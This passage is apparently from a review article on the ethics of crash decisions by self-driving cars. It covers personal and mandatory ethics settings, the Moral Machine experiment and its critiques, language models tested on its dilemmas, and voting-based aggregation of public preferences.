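All these studies rely on what people say they would do. In 2015 nobody could buy a car with a known crash rule, and answering "unlikely" had no consequences. Such surveys are good at showing how answers shift when researchers change one detail, such as adding a relative or a law, but poor at predicting how many people would refuse a real car. A scenario about dying in a crash makes people focus on something they might think less about in a showroom, where they also weigh price and comfort. The scenarios also left out how likely each party was to be injured. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* presents evidence that this risk, which earlier experiments had mostly ignored, is critical to people's decisions.

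More realistic experiments have the same limitation. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, participants trained with videos of a self-driving car and then watched one in which it was about to drive off a cliff to avoid a group of pedestrians. They could override the car and drive into the pedestrians, but the video stopped before either outcome, and the researchers asked what they would decide. Intentions to buy are even less relevant for robotaxis, since passengers don't buy the car.

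### One setting for everyone

If private choices lead to the worse outcome, the law could instead impose a single crash rule on every car. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, summarise Gogoll and Müller's case for such a mandatory ethics setting. Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings would have socially unwanted results, and that a common setting that minimises the risk of harm is in people's considered interest, even if it sometimes sacrifices the passenger. In the payoff table, a mandatory setting lowers everyone's risk from 5 to 1, so a purely selfish person who both walks and drives has good reason to vote for it.

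The main objection is that people may not see it that way, as the fifth and sixth surveys suggest. The rule is also not in everyone's interest, because a person who never walked would face no risk if all cars protected their passengers, but a risk of 1 under the mandatory setting. Defenders can reply that almost everyone crosses roads, and that the experiments by Martin and colleagues show how much opinions change once people remember that they do.

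A legislature would also have to decide what an impartial setting is. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% risk of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% risk. Going straight minimises expected deaths, with 0.9 compared with 1.8 for swerving. The philosopher Derek Leben, drawing on John Rawls, would minimise the risk to whoever is worst off, and so would swerve. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive because a person who did not know which of the four they would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved.

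*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both mandatory and personal settings on the grounds that programming a car to choose one human life over another causes serious moral damage. But Hübner and White's point about unprogrammed reactions also applies here, because a car without an ethics setting still does something in a crash.

### A knob for the passenger

Contissa and colleagues would leave the choice to the passenger, as Jason Millar had proposed for the tunnel problem. Their imaginary "ethical knob" has an altruistic mode that puts other people first, an impartial mode that counts all lives equally, and an egoistic mode that puts passengers first. The setting matters only when the passenger is in danger. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it minimises deaths whatever the setting.

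The argument for the knob is mainly legal. A driver who kills pedestrians to escape a danger he did not create may avoid punishment by pleading necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is not in danger and so may not have this defence, especially if the car kills many to save one. The knob lets the passenger, whose own life is at stake, make the decision, although he might still have to pay compensation.

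When outcomes are uncertain, the knob sets a weight *x* between 0 and 1 for the passenger's life, and another person's life gets 1 − *x*. The car compares the weighted risks, as a trajectory planner does, and chooses the option with the lower one. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving carries a 50% risk for the passenger, and going straight carries a 90% risk for a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although a car that weighted both lives equally would.

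The danger is that people will turn the dial to its selfish end. At *x* = 0.95, a car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues answer that the law should limit how selfish a setting can be, that a manufacturer who allowed illegal settings would share the liability, and that insurers should charge more for selfish settings.

Insurance premiums could change the incentives in the payoff table. If a life is valued at $10 million, a self-protective setting gives its owner safety worth $10 a year and imposes an expected loss of $50 on pedestrians. An owner who had to pay that $50 through the premium would save money by choosing the self-sacrificing setting. This only works if insurers must pay the full value of the deaths, and a rich owner might pay the higher premium anyway.

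*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* favours a hybrid of the two systems, with mandated default settings. It draws on research into choice architecture, the study of how the way options are presented affects what people choose. Defaults matter because many people never change them.

### Instructions recorded in advance

Shaw and Schneble (2021), in *Advance Car-Crash Planning*, model their proposal on advance care planning, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. They argue that humans cannot process information fast enough in a crash and that computers cannot make ethical judgements. They therefore propose that people state their ethical preferences beforehand and that the car apply them to the situation its sensors detect. Many specialists seem to share the premise. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*,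 interviewed 46 experts, who felt that humans would ultimately be responsible for how cars behave in collisions, and that cars' decisions lack human characteristics such as gut feeling and emotion.

The proposal faces the same objection as Millar's medical analogy, that the pedestrian never consented. Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by limiting what passengers may record. For instance, a passenger could accept more risk to protect other people but could not have the car impose more risk on them than a common rule allows.

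## The Moral Machine: what millions of people chose

In their surveys on self-sacrificing cars, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked a few hundred Americans at a time about one trade-off, between passengers and pedestrians. In June 2016, they and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone can judge crash dilemmas that vary in nine ways. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made there by December 2017.

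### How the website builds a dilemma

A visitor sees two pictures of what could happen after a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one the car stays on course, and in the other it swerves. Skulls mark the people or animals who die. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy inside the car. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. Visitors can click a button to read a description of each outcome, but they have no option to call the choice a tie.

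Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 consist of two for each of six attributes of the possible victims: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. According to the manuscript version of the paper by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the program builds an age dilemma by drawing a number from one to five and then drawing that many pairs of characters who share a sex but differ in age, such as a girl and a woman, or a man and an old man. It puts the younger member of each pair in one group and the older in the other. For a dilemma about numbers, it creates two identical groups and adds at least one extra character to one of them.

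The program then varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether either group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians have a green light, a red light or no signal. This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each of about 1.4 million line-ups, or roughly 26 million dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

At the end of a session, the site shows visitors which character they spared most often and how their priorities compare with other people's. It also invites them to answer questions about themselves. About 586,000 did, and they were an unusual group. Only 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

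The researchers checked how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting can't correct for whatever drew people to the site, because it assumes, for example, that a 60-year-old woman who used the site thinks like other women of 60. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

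### From clicks to a measurement

Each click reflects several attributes at once. A visitor who spares a girl crossing on green over an old man crossing on red may care about age, the law or both. To separate them, the researchers calculated the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute. This is the difference between how often respondents spare characters with the attribute and how often they spare characters without it, averaged over everything else that varies.

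Suppose respondents judge 200 dilemmas (an invented number), each with one young and one old pedestrian. In each dilemma, one pedestrian has a green light and the other has a red one.

| Who has the green light | Dilemmas | Young pedestrian spared | Old pedestrian spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young pedestrian | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| The old pedestrian | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Respondents spare the young pedestrian in 150 of the 200 dilemmas, or 75%, and the old one in 25%, so the AMCE of being young is 0.50. They spare the pedestrian with the green light in 90 + 40 = 130 dilemmas, or 65%, and the other in 35%, so the AMCE of crossing legally is 0.30. We can estimate both effects from the same answers because each age group has the green light equally often. If the young pedestrian had it in 180 of the 200 dilemmas, and people judged as before, the young would survive 174 times. The apparent effect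 of age would rise to 0.74 because it would include some of the effect of crossing legally. The website randomises the attributes to avoid this, and the researchers reweighted the data where some combinations appeared more often than others.

An AMCE does not measure how many people hold a view. An effect of 0.50 could mean that half the respondents always spare the young and the other half ignore age, or that three-quarters always spare the young and a quarter always spare the old.

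The size of an effect also depends on which groups the dilemmas compare. In the main data, an age dilemma always set a younger group against an older one. The researchers later added some dilemmas between similar groups, such as young against young, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, because each of two similar groups is spared half the time on average, whatever people prefer. The effect of numbers would not change. An AMCE is therefore better for ranking preferences within the experiment than for measuring how much more people value one life than another.

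### Whom people spared

The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, for larger groups over smaller ones and for the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49, meaning the younger group survived in about three-quarters of the dilemmas. The preference for the larger group grew with the number of extra lives at stake.

The other preferences were weaker. In descending order, respondents favoured people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, executives over homeless people, fit people over large people, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, or about 53 choices out of 100 against 47. The conflict between passengers and pedestrians, which was central to the 2015 surveys, made less difference here than any other factor except whether the car stayed on course.

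The researchers also compared each type of character with an ordinary adult, using the random dilemmas in which the character appeared alone. Respondents were most likely to spare a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult, and a cat 16 points less often. They spared criminals less often than dogs. The gaps are smaller than the main effects partly because the opposing group was random and could contain up to five characters of any kind.

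Preferences differed little between demographic groups. The researchers examined the answers of 492,921 people by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and no subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women spared female characters more often than male ones, though the preference was weaker among men.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by calculating nine AMCEs for each. They converted these to a common scale and used an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar countries into larger groups, which produced three clusters.

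The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French influence. Respondents in the Eastern cluster showed a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status than those in the other clusters, while Southern respondents showed a stronger preference for sparing both. Southern respondents also more strongly favoured sparing women and fit people, but had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

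The common scale shows where a country stands relative to the others, so it can make moderate differences look like opposites. Respondents in a country ranked near the bottom for sparing the young may still spare them much more often than the old. Edmond Awad, the lead researcher, told MIT News that people everywhere agreed on the main preferences to some degree, but the degree varied between groups and countries.

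Some of this variation follows known differences between societies. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Characteristic of the country | Preference that is stronger where it is higher | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing the larger group | 0.50 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of high status | 0.41 |
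| Income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 |

Awad and colleagues suggest reasons for several of these patterns but do not claim to have established causes. Collectivist cultures stress respect for older people, which could explain their weaker preference for sparing the young. In poorer countries with weak institutions, people see rules broken more often and may be more forgiving of a pedestrian who ignores a red light. People who live with great inequality may carry it into their judgements, or a society's attitude to equality may shape both its level of inequality and its people's judgements.

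They regard the correlations as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample. Pure noise would be unlikely to reproduce known cultural differences, but the correlations are weaker evidence against bias, because the sample may be skewed to different degrees in different places. In a country where few people are online, visitors to an MIT website are probably less typical of the population than in a country where almost everyone is. The country samples also ranged from 101 people to 448,125.

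### The classic trolley cases in 42 countries

The website also had a "Classic" mode, without cars. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 people's answers to three trolley cases. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway wagon from five people towards one. Footbridge is Thomson's case of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the wagon. In Loop, which falls between these two, a man diverts the wagon on to a side track that leads back to the five, and they survive only because the body of the one person on that track stops the wagon.

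Averaged over countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, which the researchers take as a sign of basic mental processes shared across cultures. Acceptance levels varied between countries, most of all in Footbridge. The 51% for Footbridge is high compared with the older surveys, in which most people disapproved of the push. Awad and colleagues note that acceptance has been rising among younger generations, but that the make-up of their sample could also explain the high figure. Of the participants who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

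The researchers were particularly interested in relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other studies had found that people trust someone less if that person approves of sacrificing one to save five, so people who approve should have more to lose where friends are hard to replace. Consistent with this, relational mobility correlated with accepting the sacrifice across the countries where it had been measured (0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge). The association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. Asian countries, which differ greatly from one another, accounted for most of the association. Rahwan said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

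The follow-up shows that people's judgements depend on how a death comes about as well as on who dies. The self-driving car dilemmas vary the victims in great detail, but vary how they die only by whether the car stays on course or swerves. A country's preference for saving the larger group in those dilemmas may therefore not extend to a manoeuvre that uses one person's body to shield others.

### Certain deaths and cartoon victims

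The Moral Machine's scenarios assume that a car can identify everyone in front of it and predict with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is technologically unrealistic, and say that adding uncertainty would have made the experiment unmanageable. This limits how engineers can use the results, because a real car has to trade one person's risk against another's. Someone who always spares a child over an old man has not said whether they would raise the old man's risk of death from 1% to 5% to lower the child's from 3% to 2%.

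Visitors may also fail to recognise a doctor or an executive from a small cartoon figure. The researchers tested this by comparing answers given with and without the written description. The effects were larger when visitors had read it, which suggests that unclear pictures weakened the measured preferences rather than created them. But people who open a description may also be more careful, so the description may not explain the whole difference. Answers from phones, where the characters are smaller and visitors see one outcome at a time, showed the same preferences in the same order as answers from desktop computers.

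These checks do not address the concern that people treat a game differently from a real decision about lives. The site presents a series of dilemmas and ends with a personal profile to share with friends. The researchers found the same order of preferences when they used only each person's first complete session, before visitors could adjust their answers in response to their profile.

### When people may choose equal treatment

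The most serious objection is that respondents had no way to decline the comparison. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that a website that makes people choose between men and women cannot show whether they want cars to ignore gender. If respondents had been made to choose between black and white people, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean they wanted racist cars on the road.

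In their first study, they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain directly how manufacturers should program cars. About half the participants had to choose which of two groups to save and which to kill, such as men or women. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% chose equal treatment on the question about children and elderly people. It was the most popular answer to every one of the eight questions except whether to save more or fewer people.

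A second study, of 843 Americans, reworded the third option to mention killing openly. It said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other also considered personal features, such as age and gender. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car.

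In *Reply to*, their response in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the first study used the word "kill" in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. They suggest that the equal option could be described just as accurately as saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The more neutral wording of the second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

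They also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age by deciding on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the measured effect of age would have disappeared. This argument is less convincing, because the two groups in the age dilemmas are always the same size, which is what people care about most, and contain the same mix of sexes. A visitor who thinks age should matter only as a last resort will often have little else to base a choice on, and will appear in the data as favouring the young.

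The researchers' best evidence comes from previously unpublished data from another part of the website. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant treating them equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was the midpoint for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course versus swerving. For species, numbers, age and obeying the law, the most common setting was away from the midpoint, and settings clearly leaned the same way as people's choices in the dilemmas. The only real reversal was on status, where people had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but mostly chose to treat them equally on the slider. Awad and colleagues see this as a possible implicit bias that the visitors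 would be unhappy to find in a real car.

Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on earlier clicks, so someone who wanted equality had to drag it to the middle and might have stopped short. The pattern was the same among people who had moved the relevant slider, but this does not remove the influence of the starting point.

The two teams' data now agree on most attributes. People want cars to save more lives and to ignore gender, fitness and wealth, even if they choose by those traits when given no other option. The remaining disagreement is mainly about children. Most people choose equal treatment when a question offers it in words, but visitors who used a slider to weigh a baby against an elderly person leaned towards the baby. Neither method shows which answer better represents what people want. This matters in practice because Germany's ethics commission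 ruled out distinctions by age in 2017.

### Language models given the same dilemmas

Researchers have since put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers have begun to build these models into systems that make safety-critical decisions, including some for driving. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. They ranged from 270 million to a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

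Takemoto generated 10,000 dilemmas from the same nine attributes and gave all models identical prompts. Models that reason at length before answering received only the first 5,000, because they took longer. He then calculated nine AMCEs for each model and measured their distance from the human ones by squaring the nine differences, adding them and taking the square root. The human AMCEs are 0.49 for sparing the young and 0.06 for staying on course. A model that scored 0.19 and 0.46 on these and matched people on the other seven would have a distance of √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.5.

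Larger models tended to be closer to the human results. The distance *D* shrank with the number of parameters *S* roughly as *D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10), and this relationship explained half of the variation between models. Ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by only about 21%, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many. Models that reasoned at length were closer to people than others of similar size, especially among the smaller models. Newer models were no closer once Takemoto had accounted for size, but 95% of those he tested came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to detect a trend. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates because their developers do not publish them.

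Takemoto calls closeness to the human results "alignment", but cautions that this means agreement with the average respondent, who was most often Western, and not with a universal moral standard. The sliders make this caution more important because visitors mostly rejected a preference for executives over homeless people when they could state their view directly. A model that treated the two groups equally would still be further from the human AMCEs than one that reproduced the preference shown in the visitors' choices.

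## Turning votes into a rule: whose preferences should count

The Moral Machine website recorded millions of conflicting choices, but a car in an emergency can take only one action. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the website's data to build a program that chooses the action. Because philosophers have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, the designers propose that a car follow an approximation based on many people's opinions. The result is a collectively chosen rule, although the voters clicked on pictures of crashes and never saw the rule itself. The designers meant the program as a last resort, for cases where no manoeuvre avoids the crash and no law settles what to do.

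### From clicks to weights

The designers began with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They described every outcome with 23 numbers. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally. Twenty more count the characters of each type, such as men, female doctors or dogs, and the last is the total number of characters.

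The program then fits a model to each voter. It assumes that the voter attaches a utility to each outcome *x*:

*U*(*x*) = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₂₃*x*₂₃ + noise

Here *x*₁ to *x*₂₃ are the outcome's 23 numbers and *β*₁ to *β*₂₃ are the voter's weights. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½, which allows for people who answer similar questions differently. The voter prefers the outcome with the higher utility. So if one outcome's weighted sum exceeds the other's by *d*, the voter prefers it with probability Φ(*d*), the chance that a standard normal variable is below *d*.

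Suppose a voter's weights are −0.5 for each adult killed, −0.9 for each child killed and +0.3 if the victims were crossing illegally. Killing two adults who are crossing illegally scores −0.7, and killing one child in the car scores −0.9. The difference is 0.2 and Φ(0.2) is 0.58, so the model predicts this voter would spare the child 58% of the time. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

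Consulting 1.3 million models in an emergency would take too long, so the program averages everyone's weights beforehand. In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

This gives more influence to people who answer consistently. The noise is the same size for everyone, so the model can represent a voter who always spares the child only by giving that voter larger weights. Larger weights affect the average more, but someone who hesitates may care just as much. Noothigattu and colleagues make a related point about a system for allocating donated kidneys. If people favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean society values the young patient nine times as highly.

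### Three voters, two winners

Averaging weights is one way to combine opinions, but other sensible methods can give different answers. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit a wall, an oncoming car, a cyclist or a pedestrian crossing on red. Three voters rank these options from most to least acceptable.

| The car hits | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | First places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
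| The pedestrian | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2 | 6 |
| The wall | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1 | 7 |
| The oncoming car | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 0 | 4 |
| The cyclist | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 0 | 1 |

Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins, so the car hits the pedestrian. The Borda count awards three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last. The option with the most points wins, so the car hits the wall. Two of the voters rank hitting the pedestrian first, but the third ranks it last, while all three rank hitting the wall first or second.

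The Borda count also has a weakness, because options that nobody ranks first can change whom the car hits. Nobody ranks the oncoming car or the cyclist first, but without those two options the pedestrian would beat the wall by two points to one.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their system avoids both problems. Their theorem covers every aggregation rule that counts all voters equally, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because voters moved it up their rankings. These include plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules. When the preferences come from the averaged model, the option with the highest weighted sum wins or ties for first under all of them. This is because if option A has a higher sum than option B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common in the model as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule with the three properties therefore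 can't choose B and reject A. They also prove that under the Borda count, dropping losing options never changes the winner.

The theorem holds because the program averages the voters' weights before it applies a voting rule. In the averaged model, preferences scatter evenly around one set of weights, whereas the three voters in the table form two groups. Once the groups are merged, the usual voting rules all give the same result. The contested decision was to average the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues say that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately, but their theorem would not cover it.

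### What 98% accuracy means

To test the averaged model, the designers ran it on 3,000 dilemmas. For each, they also sampled individual voters' models, took a ranking from each model and applied the Borda count. The two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten, so averaging the models rarely changes the decision. The test can't show whether the individual models describe the voters correctly, or whether the decisions are right.

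The individual models are probably rough, because Moral Machine voters made only about 14 comparisons on 23 features. In simulations with 20 features and voters whose true preferences the designers knew, the method found the right winner 74.6% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 88.2% of the time with 100. The designers expect much of the error to cancel out over a million voters, and later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution. The designers also point to a version of the method for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

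LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to any test of this kind. He argues that using dilemmas to validate a machine's decisions misunderstands the purpose of philosophical thought experiments. The designers accept the narrower criticisms that gender and profession may have no place in such a decision and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of injury.

### What averaging does to a minority

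Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging treats people who disagree with most voters. They imagine a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same weights, and calculate how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree.

The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and its share of wins falls further as disagreement grows. By their formulas, a minority of 30% that disagrees with the majority about half of all dilemmas wins about 26% of the disputes. If the groups disagree about five-sixths of all dilemmas, it wins only about one dispute in eight. Under a simple majority vote on each dilemma, this minority would win none of the disputes, so averaging is better for it as long as everyone answers honestly.

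People have a reason to answer dishonestly if the result will control real cars. A minority that wants more protection for cyclists could exaggerate how much it cares about them. The majority could then exaggerate just enough in the opposite direction to bring the average back to its own view. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always do this. At any point where neither group gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 30%, such a point exists unless the groups disagree about more than roughly 86% of dilemmas. Nobody has to organise the exaggeration, because each person only needs to know the sizes of the groups and which way the average leans.

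Real groups are never so uniform, and Moral Machine visitors had little reason to exaggerate because their answers would not control any cars. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about a future binding vote than evidence of a flaw in the existing data.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the individual's incentive to lie, but the majority in this model then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following that person's preferences gives the minority a chance of deciding equal to its share of the voters, and nobody gains by lying. But a single draw for all cars could let one person with very unusual preferences decide everyone's safety, and with a new draw for each crash, identical crashes could end differently.

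### Who gets a vote

Any rule for combining votes also requires deciding whose votes to include. The voting program included whoever visited the website, mostly young men. In a simple average of all responses to the Moral Machine study, the country with the most respondents would count more than 4,000 times as much as the one with the fewest.

One remedy is to count only the citizens of the country where the cars drive. They live with the rule and can vote out the politicians who adopt it. Feffer and colleagues cite a finding that Swiss residents' preferences about car ethics differ from those elsewhere, which is a reason to survey people locally. But counting only citizens excludes foreign residents and tourists, whom the cars could also hit.

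Buyers have a weaker claim, because much of the risk falls on other people. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, want laws to decide instead of the market. They expect that people who could program their own cars would protect themselves, their families and people like them. The buyer of a robotaxi is a company, which can't be injured in a crash.

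The people likely to be struck have the most at stake. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults votes on whether cars must leave more room when overtaking bicycles. The 100 who cycle every day bear most of the risk, but if everyone else votes against the rule, they lose by 900 votes to 100. If the town weighted votes by risk, and each cyclist faced 20 times as much as anyone else, the cyclists would win by 2,000 to 900. They could then impose long delays on everyone else while facing little delay themselves. Children, whom a car might also hit, would have no vote under either system.

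Relying on experts also has problems. Savulescu and colleagues say we should expect policymakers to be better informed and more competent moral judges than ordinary people, but they warn that relying on philosophers alone risks a "tyranny of the unusual few". Moral theories conflict over trolley cases, and every theory rests partly on somebody's intuitions. There is also evidence that changes in wording sway philosophers too.

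### When a majority is not a reason

Some critics would give the public's preferences no weight. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, divides the argument for using them into four steps and rejects each one. First, researchers find out what the public would prefer to happen. Second, they tell owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions and that the public accepts them. Third, this agreement supposedly supplies a moral licence. Fourth, the licence permits companies to program cars that kill people outside to save those inside. The third step is the most doubtful, because the person the car kills may never have agreed to anything.

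The Moral Machine did not ask whether people would save members of their own ethnic group first, but Savulescu and colleagues think many would, since smaller trolley studies have found that people favour compatriots and sometimes discriminate by race, class or disability. No majority, however large, would justify building that ethnic preference into a car. If so, a rule needs some justification besides popularity, even when the preference behind it is less offensive than racial bias.

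Supporters of voting can answer that combining people's moral views reduces error. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others that the resulting system may be better than any one person's because individual errors cancel out. But errors cancel out only when they point in different directions, so combining views doesn't correct a prejudice that most people share, such as the one most people in many societies once held about the role of women.

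Hubert Etienne, a philosopher who specialises in AI ethics, rejects the whole approach. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of his talk *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the Moral Machine's method is incompatible with moral investigation, and theories of computational social choice, the study of algorithms for combining preferences, are a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022), in a summary of Etienne's paper of the same name, describes the moral judgements that the website recorded as fickle and error-prone.

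The warning about democracy is plausible if the program replaces a political decision. Citizens who vote on a law can read it, argue about it and campaign to repeal it, but visitors to the Moral Machine could do none of this with the 23 averaged weights. The warning has less force if a legislature debates the weights and adopts them openly.

### Surveys as evidence

The Moral Machine researchers did not ask governments to obey their results. They called the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young "building blocks" for discussion, and said policymakers might not endorse them in the end. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Jean-François Bonnefon said the team included social status to show the limits of such experiments as a guide to policy. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, nevertheless reads the study as a way to reach conclusions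 about the moral rules cars should follow. That reading is understandable, since three of the researchers, Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, helped design the voting program.

Even critics of majority rule have reasons to want evidence of what the public prefers. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, want both public opinion and moral theory to shape the rules. According to Hölzer, they think philosophers should help the public by formulating principles, working out what they imply and criticising them.

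Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. Researchers first screen the survey data. They discard answers that depend on mood or wording, check that the sample represents the population and, where possible, compare what people say with what they do. Policymakers and other deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with the moral theories that philosophers take seriously. They have more reason to adopt a preference the more theories support it, and they discard it if it conflicts with most of them.

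They apply this to the Moral Machine's results, using three theories. The strict Kantian view forbids trading some people's rights for other people's benefit. Contractualism is based on what people would choose if they did not know which potential victim they would be. Utilitarianism, as they apply it, also counts the well-being each victim could have expected in future.

| Public preference | Kantian view | Contractualism | Utilitarianism | Result |
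|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women before men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save the young before the old | Against | For, if the age gap is large | For | Needs more deliberation |

On whether the number of lives saved should matter, they let public opinion count against the Kantian view, which might require tossing a coin to choose between saving one person and saving five. In a survey about intensive care, only 2 of 109 people chose to toss a coin.

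The procedure is good at excluding preferences that no serious theory supports, but it helps less when some theories support a popular preference and others reject it, as with age. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for such cases. In a later paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu says it is still unclear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition when they conflict.

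The screening may also have been too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data robust, although the website's dilemmas lacked the equal-treatment option that was popular in Bigman and Gray's studies. Hölzer argues that surveys meant to guide policy should include that option and describe situations that cars can recognise. Current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. Children are harder to detect because they are small, so a car might protect them less well than adults even if the public had voted to favour children.

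Discussion might produce better-considered preferences than a website does. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, observe that referendums often give coarse results that don't capture the reasoning behind people's votes. Savulescu and colleagues would therefore add citizens' juries, and Feffer and colleagues also recommend deliberation. But discussion may not change many minds. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, had 217 students discuss in groups of three whether a car should put passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In some groups, one member was secretly a chatbot. The chatbot affected how people argued, but final decisions rarely changed and depended mainly on each student's initial view. A citizens' jury that meets for several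 days and hears from experts might change more minds.

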